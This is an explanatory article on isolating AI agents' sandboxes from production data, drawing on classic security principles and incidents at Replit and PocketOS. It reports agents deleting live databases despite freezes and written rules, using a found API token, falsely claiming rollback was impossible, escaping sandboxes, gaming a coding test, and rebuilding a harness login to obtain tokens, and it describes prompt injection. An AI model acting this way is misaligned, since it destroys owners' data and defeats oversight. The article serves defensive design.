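# Keeping an AI agent's sandbox separate from an organisation's production state

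## What is kept apart, and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and uses the result to choose the next one, until it has finished the task. The tools may let it run code, edit files, query a database or call another company's service. A mistake about a customer that would lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer can lead an agent with a database connection to delete the customer's record. Organisations that use agents this way increasingly run them in an isolated environment, keep live systems outside it, and let changes through only by a controlled step.

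*How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Their concern has shifted to what they call the blast radius, the most damage an error could do with the access Claude has.

### The parts

A language model only produces text. When that text is a request to run a command, other software has to run it and return the result. This software, called the harness, runs the loop, passes on tool calls and records the run. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer of tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops that turns a stateless model, one that retains nothing between calls, into an agent capable of long tasks.

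The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's code and commands run. It may be a container (a walled-off set of processes on a shared machine), a virtual machine with its own operating system, or a disposable workspace. The harness and sandbox can share a machine, but they do different jobs. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness calls the sandbox from outside, as it calls any other tool.

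The production state, which lies outside the sandbox, is the live data, code, configuration and accounts that the organisation treats as authoritative and acts on. The most important part of this definition is "acts on". For example, a firm may hold five copies of a customer's address, and the production copy is the one its billing program reads when it sends an invoice.

Many organisations also run a staging environment, which resembles production and is used to try out changes. It is easily confused with a sandbox, and one machine can serve as both, but the two have different requirements. A sandbox must be safe to break, while staging must be enough like production for test results to carry over. People are therefore tempted to copy live passwords and connections into staging, and an agent working there can then do real damage.

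### The path of one change

A hypothetical firm has 50,000 customer records. Some customers have signed up twice, and a matching program has flagged 400 pairs of records as suspected duplicates. The firm asks an agent to merge them. Each merge deletes one record and moves its phone number, order history and other data into the other record. The agent proposes 400 merges, of which 388 are right and 12 are wrong. One of the wrong merges, for example, joins the records of a father and son who share a name and address. Nobody knows at the outset which 12 are wrong.

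If no record belongs to two pairs, the task affects 800 records, or 1.6 per cent of the total, and 49,600 remain after the merges. The wrong merges damage 24 of the 800. Twelve customers lose their record, and 12 others find a stranger's details in theirs. With a sandbox separate from production, the work takes five steps.

1. The firm copies the data that the task needs into the sandbox. Here that means the customer records, and perhaps the orders that help to tell two people apart.
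2. The agent works on the copy. It compares the pairs, writes a script, runs it, finds a fault and runs it again. If it wrecks the copy, the firm discards it and makes another.
3. The firm extracts a proposed change, in this case a list of 400 merges that names, for each, the record to delete and the fields to alter. It does not take back the whole altered copy, since the live database has gone on receiving orders in the meantime and the copy would overwrite them.
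4. Someone, or some independent program, checks the proposal against the firm's rules and the evidence in the records.
5. A procedure outside the sandbox applies the accepted merges to the live database. This step is promotion.

Up to the fifth step, a wrong merge is only an entry in a list, and deleting the entry corrects it. After the merge is promoted to production, a customer is missing from the organisation's records.

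Programmers will recognise the pattern. Addy Osmani's *Sandboxing* advises them to treat an agent's output like an untrusted pull request, a code change proposed by an outside contributor, which maintainers review and then merge or refuse. The pattern is less familiar for data. A clerk who merges duplicate customer records usually does so directly in the live system, but under the five steps the firm handles 400 record edits with some of the formality of a software release.

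### Three controls that people confuse

Separation determines where an agent's actions take effect. Least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires, limits what those actions can reach. Approval determines which changes proceed. One product may supply all three, and sources group them differently. Anthropic's engineers distinguish supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and they count both sandboxes and network restrictions as limits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists sandboxing, approval gates and permissions as separate dimensions of a harness's design. This second division is more useful here because each control fails in a different way when used alone.

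Suppose the firm relies on separation. It copies the customer database into the sandbox, along with the application's settings file, which contains the password for the live database. The agent's script fails on the copy. While looking for the cause, the agent finds the password, connects to the live database and completes the merges there. Working on a separate copy did not protect the live database, because the sandbox also contained the password for it.

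Now suppose that the firm relies on least privilege and lets the agent work on the live database through a narrow account. The account can only alter and delete customer records, so it cannot read the payroll or drop a table. But the agent needs that permission for all 400 merges, and the 12 wrong ones take effect as immediately as the 388 right ones. No narrower permission would have stopped the wrong merges and still let the agent do its work.

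Approval alone does no better. The agent works on the live database with an administrator's account, and an employee confirms each command. The agent asks to run a script whose name suggests that it merges pairs, and the employee agrees. The script also empties a table of addresses that looked unused but that the billing program needs. The employee could judge only what the request displayed, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them closely.

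The other two are still not enough without approval. If the firm has a well-sealed sandbox and tight permissions but no check before promotion, the procedure in the fifth step will carry all 400 merges into production, including the wrong ones.

A firm can relax one control somewhat when another is strong, but it cannot do without any of them. Osmani points out that without a sandbox every command carries real risk and someone has to review each one, whereas with a sandbox a reviewer can look at only the final result. Anthropic's engineers similarly argue that tight boundaries allow an agent to run unattended, and they add that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

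Governments advise the same combination. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend isolation, strict privilege controls and human approval for high-impact actions. They also want organisations to treat agent security as part of ordinary cyber security, which is sensible because most of the ideas involved are decades old.

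### Saltzer and Schroeder: privileges and keys

In the early 1970s, several people often shared one large computer, and its designers had to stop users from reading or ruining each other's work. Jerome Saltzer had worked on Multics, one of the first such systems built with serious attention to security. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he drew five design principles from that experience in a 1974 article, and a year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded it into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles.

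One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's primary reason is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it suits an agent that merges the wrong pair by mistake. They add that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine if few programs held it.

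Another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Despite its name, the principle isn't about separate environments. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham and mention bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. The approval gate in the five-step path comes from this principle. At the gate, an action waits until a person or an independent check allows it. If the agent holds one key and the reviewer the other, a mistaken agent cannot change the live records unless the reviewer also makes a mistake.

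The same tutorial calls separation of environments "complete isolation", in which a system divides its users into compartments and neither information nor control can flow between them. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that a user of such a system might as well have a private computer. Most useful work needs some flow between compartments, so they describe protection in general as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. An agent's sandbox needs a door as well as a wall, or the merges would never reach the customers' records.

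Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings". A design that breaks one is not necessarily wrong, but it deserves careful review.

### Clark and Wilson: trusted data and certified procedures

Much early work on computer security served the military, whose chief worry was disclosure. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that where a computer runs a company's operations and controls its assets, the primary concern is instead the integrity of the data. In the invented firm, for example, 12 wrong merges reveal no secret to anyone outside but leave the firm's records false.

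Their remedy came from bookkeeping. A workshop met that October to discuss the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* sums up the proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. In a well-formed transaction, a user can change trusted data only by running a procedure that somebody has certified to take the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry accounts match every debit with a credit. Separation of duties means that no one person controls a transaction from end to end, so whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. The audit trail records enough to reconstruct what happened.

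Promotion is a well-formed transaction in this sense. The agent may write whatever it likes inside the sandbox. The live database accepts changes only from the firm's merge procedure, which can reject a change that would delete a customer with an unpaid invoice or leave an order without an owner. But a certified procedure guarantees little more than that a change is well formed. Merging the father's and son's records deletes one record, alters another and leaves every order with an owner, so the procedure accepts it. Separation of duty has to catch such errors, which requires a second party to check whether the two records describe the same person.

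### The ISO control

Software management has an idea similar to the one Clark and Wilson took from accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022), an international standard intended for organisations of every type and size, sets out requirements for managing information security. Its control 8.31, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*, reads: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured."

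The detail is in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, whose text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). The stated purpose is to protect production from what developers and testers do. Under the guidance an organisation should:

- run development and production in different domains, for example in separate virtual or physical environments;
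- lay down rules and authorisation for moving software into production;
- try changes in a testing or staging environment before applying them;
- keep sensitive information out of development and testing unless those environments have equivalent controls.

No single person should also be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. So all three controls appear under a heading that mentions only separation, which may explain some of the confusion between them.

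The guidance allows for organisations that deliberately do some testing in production, for example by releasing a change to a small group of live users first. Under the neighbouring control 8.32, each change should be authorised, tested and recorded, and have a fall-back plan. Control 8.33 covers copies of live data used in testing. Each copy should be separately authorised and its use logged, sensitive details should be removed or masked, and the copy should be deleted once the tests end.

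These rules fit the five steps closely, but they were written for human developers moving software between environments, and some of the advice depends on this. For example, the guidance recommends environment labels in menus to reduce the risk of error. The labels help a person who would stop on noticing the word "production", but they do not block any action.

### What agents change

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) attributes the new risks of agents to their autonomy and their connections to other systems. It lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability among these risks. Three differences between an agent and a human employee are particularly important for keeping the sandbox separate from production.

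The most obvious difference between an agent and a clerk is speed. A clerk who spends two minutes merging each pair of records needs more than 13 hours for 400 pairs, and an angry customer may well call before the clerk finishes. An agent's script can apply all 400 merges in seconds. When agents deleted live data at the coding platform Replit and the software company PocketOS, nobody had time to intervene.

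Agents also improvise. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a codebase's stored history for the answers to a coding test. They do not expect better models to solve this because, they say, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A list of forbidden actions is therefore a weak defence. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised against such lists under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which denies access unless there is a reason to permit it. They also did not count features that only prevent mistakes as security. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave production alone is such a feature, since it influences what the agent tends to do but does not change what it can access.

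Finally, an agent may follow instructions that outsiders have planted in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. This can happen because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Vetting the tool that fetches the text does not remove the danger. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still delivers a file containing planted instructions to the model.

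The invented firm's customer records have a notes field that customers can fill in through a web form. One customer falsely writes there that the account at the next address is also his and should be merged with his own. If the agent acts on this claim in the sandbox, it adds a wrong merge to the list of proposals, which the check may still catch. If the agent is working directly on the live database, it changes another customer's record straight away.

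## How an agent's error becomes damage to live systems

The damage from an agent's mistakes depends on how likely the agent is to make them and on what it can reach at the time. Simple arithmetic separates these two factors and helps explain the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, where the agents could reach far more than their users believed.

### A simple model of loss

Let R be the set of all the effects that an agent could have on live systems with the access available to it. Altering one customer's address may be in R, and so may deleting the whole customer table. Each effect e has a probability p(e), the chance that the agent causes it during a task, and a damage d(e), which a firm can measure in money, hours or lost records. If the effects do not overlap, then:

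- expected loss = the sum of p(e) × d(e) over every effect e in R
- worst case = the largest d(e) of any effect in R

The worst case is the blast radius.

Suppose the invented firm gives its agent direct access to the live database, including the right to delete any of its 50,000 customer records. On a typical run, the agent makes its 12 wrong merges and damages 24 records. Suppose also, for illustration, that it deletes the entire table on one run in 10,000. The expected loss per run is then about 29 records (24 + 50,000 ÷ 10,000). Wrong merges account for most of that average, but the rare deletion is what makes it possible to lose all 50,000 records in a single run.

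A better model or a better check on its behaviour lowers the probabilities. Anthropic reports that the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, catches roughly 83 per cent of overeager actions before they take effect. If that rate applied to the deletion of the table, the deletion would add 0.85 records to the expected loss instead of 5, but the worst case would still be a loss of 50,000 records.

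Separation removes effects from R. Suppose the firm moves the agent into a sandbox whose only route to the live data is a promotion service that accepts only merges, at most 400 in a batch. Whatever the agent submits, one batch can delete at most 400 records and alter at most 400 others. The number of records exposed to deletion falls by a factor of 125. Deleting the table is no longer in R because the service has no procedure for it, so the firm does not need to estimate how likely the agent is to try. The 12 wrong merges are still in R because the service accepts requests of that kind. The expected loss therefore falls only from 29 records to 24, and the firm needs a check on each merge to lower it further.

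The cap also applies only to a single batch. If the agent could submit batches without pause, 124 batches would reduce 50,000 records to 400. The firm therefore has to limit how often the service accepts a batch, or check the results of each batch before the service accepts another.

Anthropic uses the same two factors to describe the risk of its own deployments. Its engineers write that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain capabilities and access. They expect organisations to keep widening that access, because organisations give up more by refusing to use agents as the agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Even so, the company judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for release in April 2026.

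The risk also depends on the number of tasks. At one deletion in 10,000 runs, a firm that makes 1,000 runs a year has a nearly 10 per cent chance of losing the table within the year. If a new model is ten times as reliable and the firm responds by giving it ten times as many tasks, the chance stays the same.

In practice, R is the hardest part of the model to get right. A firm can easily list the access it meant to grant, but R contains everything the agent can actually reach.

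### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent in ordinary language, which its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app there. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that a file of standing instructions prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. During this freeze, the agent reported that the database appeared empty. It then ran `db:push`, a command developers commonly use to make a database's structure match their code. The live data disappeared, including 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company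 profiles.

At the time, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, so an agent running ordinary development commands was running them on live data. SaaStr concedes that its team had never imagined the environments shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said that this should never be possible.

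In the model's terms, the freeze was an attempt to lower p(e) and left R unchanged. A freeze that removed the agent's permission to write to the database would have taken the deletion out of R. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture at the time gave users no way to enforce such a freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Neither statement was true. A backup existed, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out in a sceptical article that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. By SaaStr's account, however, the agent had no access to the company's documentation on backups. The false statements could have made the loss permanent, because an owner who believes recovery is impossible may not attempt it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing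 what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Some of the story rests on weak evidence. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated this as the explanation. But a language model asked to explain its own action produces plausible text whether or not it is accurate, and this agent was also wrong about the backups. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project. According to heise online, Lemkin himself called it a demo app, although it held real data. He put his loss at around 100 hours of work, so the lasting harm was modest. The evidence about the shared database is stronger, since Replit acknowledged the fault and changed the design.

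Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, a design it still documents, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also promised a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr believes that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

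PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X of how an agent deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, has confirmed part of Crane's account. Both had something at stake, as Crane was dealing with angry customers and had contacted lawyers, while Railway had its reputation as a host to protect.

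According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a widely used coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

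The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

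Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the programming interface (API) carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. Railway then recovered the database. Its servers could not have recorded the agent's task, which file held the token or why the agent deleted the volume, so Crane is the main source for those details.

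The accounts conflict on several points:

- **The token.** Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token, so that each one gave full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, and Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Railway is right that a narrower token existed, but Abdelwahab admits that the company's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint also has some substance. An account, workspace or project token differs from the others in where it works, and none of the three is limited to a job such as managing domains.
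- **The environment.** Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane describes a staging task. Both descriptions can be true, because the task concerned staging and the token reached production.
- **The outage.** Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, gives it as more than 30 hours. In Crane's post that figure is the time since the deletion, during which Railway had not told him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were operating again, with large gaps in their records.
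- **The recovery.** Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports instead that a three-month gap remained. That may describe the position before Railway's recovery, but the published accounts do not settle it.

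### Why the staging label was no boundary

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's talk of panic. A human newcomer could easily have made the same guess, though, because Railway offers separate environments so that an action in one does not affect another.

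The parts of the agent's request that mattered were the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's server had to check that the token was valid and covered that volume. It was valid, and because it was an account-wide token, it covered every volume that PocketOS had. Nothing in the request showed that the agent's task concerned staging, and no rule on the server depended on this, so the token determined what the agent could do.

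If the agent had been able to access only a project token for staging, the server would have rejected its request to delete a production volume. At worst, PocketOS would have lost a staging volume, which it could have rebuilt. A credential broker, which holds keys outside the sandbox and uses them on the agent's behalf, would also have prevented the agent from obtaining the domain token.

Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The distinction may matter for assigning blame, but it doesn't change the loss, because a token that the agent can find and use is part of its access. A firm has to search the agent's machine for passwords and tokens as thoroughly as the agent might to know its own R. R may grow on the same machine when the firm upgrades the model, because more capable models are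 better at finding ways around restrictions.

Written rules failed here too. Cursor's own instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added safety rules for the project. Crane concluded that enforcement has to come from the API and the tokens instead. Railway's engineer similarly thinks a token's permissions should match the task.

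### Backups and a delay before deletion

Besides changing an error's probability and reach, a firm can reduce d(e), the damage, by making the error reversible. Lemkin and Crane both recovered data, but neither could have counted on doing so. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that he had no backup, and Crane depended on copies that he did not control.

PocketOS's scheduled backups were stored with the data they were meant to protect. Railway's *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab describes what happened more mildly, saying that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and The Deep Dive reports that the company restored PocketOS from these within an hour. A copy on the same volume is useless once someone deletes the volume,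 but it does let a firm reverse a bad edit, such as a script that overwrites every phone number. Crane's claim that such a copy protects against no failure that matters is therefore too strong.

Backups need separate credentials that the agent cannot reach, because moving them to another site does not help if one token can delete both the backups and the original data. SaaStr adds that organisations should test their recovery procedures without relying on what an agent says about them.

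Backups also have to last long enough for someone to notice the error. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. People notice a missing database at once, but the father and son whose records the invented firm merged may not complain until the next invoice. By then the daily backups from before the merge may be gone. Restoring an older copy of the whole database would also erase every order received since it was made. For small errors like this, the firm needs a way to reverse individual changes instead of relying on full backups.

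A provider can make deletion reversible by postponing it. In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period during which a customer could restore a deleted volume with one click (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). Until then, deletion had been final. The grace period applied to volumes that people deleted through the dashboard, but the API still deleted volumes immediately.

This gap had already caused a loss eleven days before the PocketOS incident. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that failed because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one through the API, but chose the one that held the production data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. The employee did not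 mention the disaster backups, so a customer in this position could not assume that Railway would offer the kind of recovery PocketOS later received.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. It gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays the deletion of backups as well. A delay suits errors by agents because agents can otherwise act too fast for people to intervene. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had nearly two days left to cancel the deletion.

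The delay has caused some confusion. In August 2026 meirelon complained, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, that Railway reported a volume as deleted although it still appeared in the list of volumes. The user had repeated the deletion several times before learning that the first request had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. The volume did not appear in the dashboard, and the deletion could be cancelled only through an emailed link. An agent could likewise conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more drastic method. The user proposed a message saying that the volume was "queued for deletion", which would make that less likely.

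In another support thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's automated support said that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the delay before a volume is deleted. This is inconvenient for a customer who wants the data gone, but it makes the protection reliable, because if a token could cancel the delay, an agent holding that token could cancel it too.

A delay of this kind protects only storage volumes, and an agent with a direct database connection can do great damage without deleting one, for example by emptying a table. The Replit agent destroyed Lemkin's data through a database command, so a grace period for deleted volumes would not have helped him.

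### Later incidents and the missing comparison

In July, Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security site that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. The article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), presents the case as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted permissions.

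A case from September 2026 is more detailed, though it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear out the old test copy, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* explains that the script protected junctions at the top level but not those nested further down. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore them, and he had no remote copy.

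The developer had asked for separation and the agent's folder looked separate, but the links made the live files part of R. The history was on the same machine as the files. If the account is accurate, this case involved both the hidden access and the backup mistake seen in the PocketOS incident.

A claim from October 2026 is less well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server, and the word "reportedly" suggests that the facts are not firmly established.

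Reports like these cannot be used to estimate the probability of a loss, because they do not record how many agents worked without harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells security products for this kind of problem. Press coverage is also biased, because journalists do not report cases where an agent wrecks a disposable sandbox.

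No published study appears to have compared losses with and without separation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The case for separation therefore rests on the mechanism, for which Replit and PocketOS provide good evidence. Researchers could estimate the benefit without risking anyone's records by giving the same agents the same tasks on a dummy production system, first with direct access and then through a promotion service, and counting the damaged records in each case.

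## Separating the agent's control software, its sandbox and its records

A sandbox limits an agent's access only if the agent cannot alter the software that enforces the limit. A firm that builds one therefore has to decide where to run the agent's code, where to run the software that controls the agent (the harness), and where to keep the records of the run. The easiest choice is to put all three in one container. Anthropic and Microsoft both started that way and then stopped, partly because of crashes and partly because of what the agent's code could reach.

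### One container for everything

The first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, ran in a single container. This let the harness edit files directly through the operating system, and the engineers did not have to design interfaces between the parts. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, also calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes.

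When a container failed, the history of the run disappeared with it. Suppose the invented firm's agent has compared 250 of its 400 pairs of customer records when its container crashes. The firm loses the merges proposed so far and the evidence behind them, so the agent has to start again from the first pair.

Anthropic's engineers spent time reviving containers that had stopped responding. They could monitor a container only through a stream of events, in which a harness fault, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. They could have found the cause by opening a command line inside the container, but the container often held customers' data, so in practice they could not debug it.

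The shared container was also a security problem because code Claude wrote ran alongside the harness's credentials. To expose them, an attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment.

Microsoft had a different form of the problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Its first design also put the harness, the generated code and the credentials on one machine. During an early test, the agent was creating a pull request on GitHub when its short-lived access token expired. It read the harness's source code to learn how the login procedure worked, then rebuilt the procedure. It asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk for later use. Without any attacker involved, the agent had replaced the part of the harness that was supposed to determine what access it received.

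Microsoft argues that more checks inside the harness would not have closed this gap. A check can inspect a command before it runs, but code on the same machine can read the check and may be able to change or disable it. In the loss model, such a check lowers p(e) but leaves R unchanged.

### Managed Agents: log, harness and sandbox

Anthropic published its new design on 8 April 2026. It has three parts, and each can fail or be replaced without the others:

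- The session is a log of everything that happens in the run. It is append-only, so the harness can add entries but not alter old ones.
- The harness holds nothing that has to survive a crash.
- The sandbox is a tool that takes a name and an input from the harness and returns a string of text.

In the firm's merge task, the parts would work together as follows.

1. The firm's request goes into the session log. A harness reads the log and passes the request to Claude.
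2. Claude asks to run a command that compares some of the records.
3. If no sandbox exists yet, the harness has one created from a standard recipe, which in this case includes a copy of the customer records.
4. The harness sends the command to the sandbox, receives the output, writes it to the log and passes it to Claude.
5. Claude chooses the next command, and the loop continues until the list of merges is complete.

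If the sandbox crashes at pair 251, the harness reports the crash to Claude as a tool error. If Claude chooses to retry, the harness has a new sandbox created from the same recipe. The recipe restores only the starting contents, so a half-finished list that existed only as a file in the old sandbox is lost. The log still contains any results the sandbox had returned. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the service saves a container's state when a session goes idle. This protects the files during a pause, but may not help if the sandbox crashes mid-task.

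If the harness crashes, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's description does not cover a crash that happens after the harness sends a command but before it records the result. The new harness cannot then tell from the log whether the command ran. Repeating a command in a sandbox does little harm because the firm can discard the copy, but repeating a merge on the live database might add the same orders to a customer's record twice.

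Anthropic does not describe how to recover the log. The control software and the sandbox can be replaced only because the log survives when they fail, so the service's operator has to protect the log as carefully as any other important database.

The log also helps when a task outgrows Claude's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then has to summarise or drop earlier material, and nobody can be sure which details Claude will need later. If a complete log is kept outside the window, the harness can retrieve those details when they are needed. At pair 390, for example, Claude might need to know why it treated two spellings of a street as the same address at pair 37.

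Another reason Anthropic made the harness replaceable is that harnesses go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became useless.

A log kept outside the sandbox also gives the firm the audit trail that Clark and Wilson wanted. A script confined to the sandbox cannot reach this log, unlike the file history that was lost in the Windows junctions case. But the log records only what passes between the harness and the sandbox. If Claude runs a script that alters 800 records and prints "done", the log contains the command and the word "done". To find out what changed, the firm has to compare the data before and after the script runs.

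The split has also made the parts easier to move. Under the old design, a customer who wanted Claude to work inside a private cloud network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness there. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers could host just the sandbox. In November, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which customers host the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history themselves. The harness and sandbox remain separate under every hosting option. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) notes that customers who host everything themselves must also patch and configure the server, database and firewall.

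### Why Claude's first response came sooner

The redesign also made the service faster. Anthropic measures the time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and Claude producing its first piece of output. The median wait fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5 per cent of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90 per cent.

In the old design the harness was inside the container, so Claude could not start until the container was ready. Every session, including those that would never run a command, had to copy the code repository, start the process and fetch pending events. In the new design, Claude can start as soon as the pending events arrive from the log. In Anthropic's June account, the sandbox starts while Claude is already reasoning, and sessions that never use a tool do not start one.

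The slowest sessions would gain most. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Claude takes 2 seconds to respond once it can start, and that setting up the container takes 3 seconds in a typical session and 28 seconds in a slow one. Removing the set-up would cut the typical wait by 60 per cent, from 5 seconds to 2, and the slow wait by 93 per cent, from 30 seconds to 2.

Anthropic gives only these percentages, without the waiting times or the number of sessions behind them. The percentages cover only the time to the first token. A session that needs a sandbox may still have to wait for it later, so tasks do not necessarily finish 60 per cent sooner.

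### OpenAI's three kinds of saved state

OpenAI similarly separates what it calls the harness from compute, its term for the sandbox. The harness also handles approvals and recovery from failures. OpenAI recommends keeping audit logs and human review outside any one container, and developers can switch sandbox providers without rewriting the agent. The feature is still in beta, so the details may change.

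OpenAI goes into more detail than Anthropic about what a developer can save. Suppose the firm's agent finishes its list on Friday afternoon and a manager will review it on Monday. The toolkit distinguishes three kinds of saved state:

- Run state restores the harness's side of the work, such as the conversation with the model and any pending approvals. On Monday the harness can continue from the point where it was waiting for the manager.
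- Session state lets the harness reconnect to the same sandbox, with the files as the agent left them.
- A snapshot is a saved copy of the files in the workspace, used to start a new sandbox. The firm could use one to give a second agent the script and the list.

The vocabulary is confusing, because "session" means the log in Anthropic's design and the sandbox in OpenAI's term "session state".

When a run starts, the toolkit uses a live sandbox if the developer supplies one. Otherwise it looks for sandbox details in the run state, then for session state the developer supplied separately. If it finds neither, it creates a new sandbox. The toolkit uses a snapshot only when it creates a new sandbox, so a developer who supplies both a live sandbox and an older snapshot will not get the older files back.

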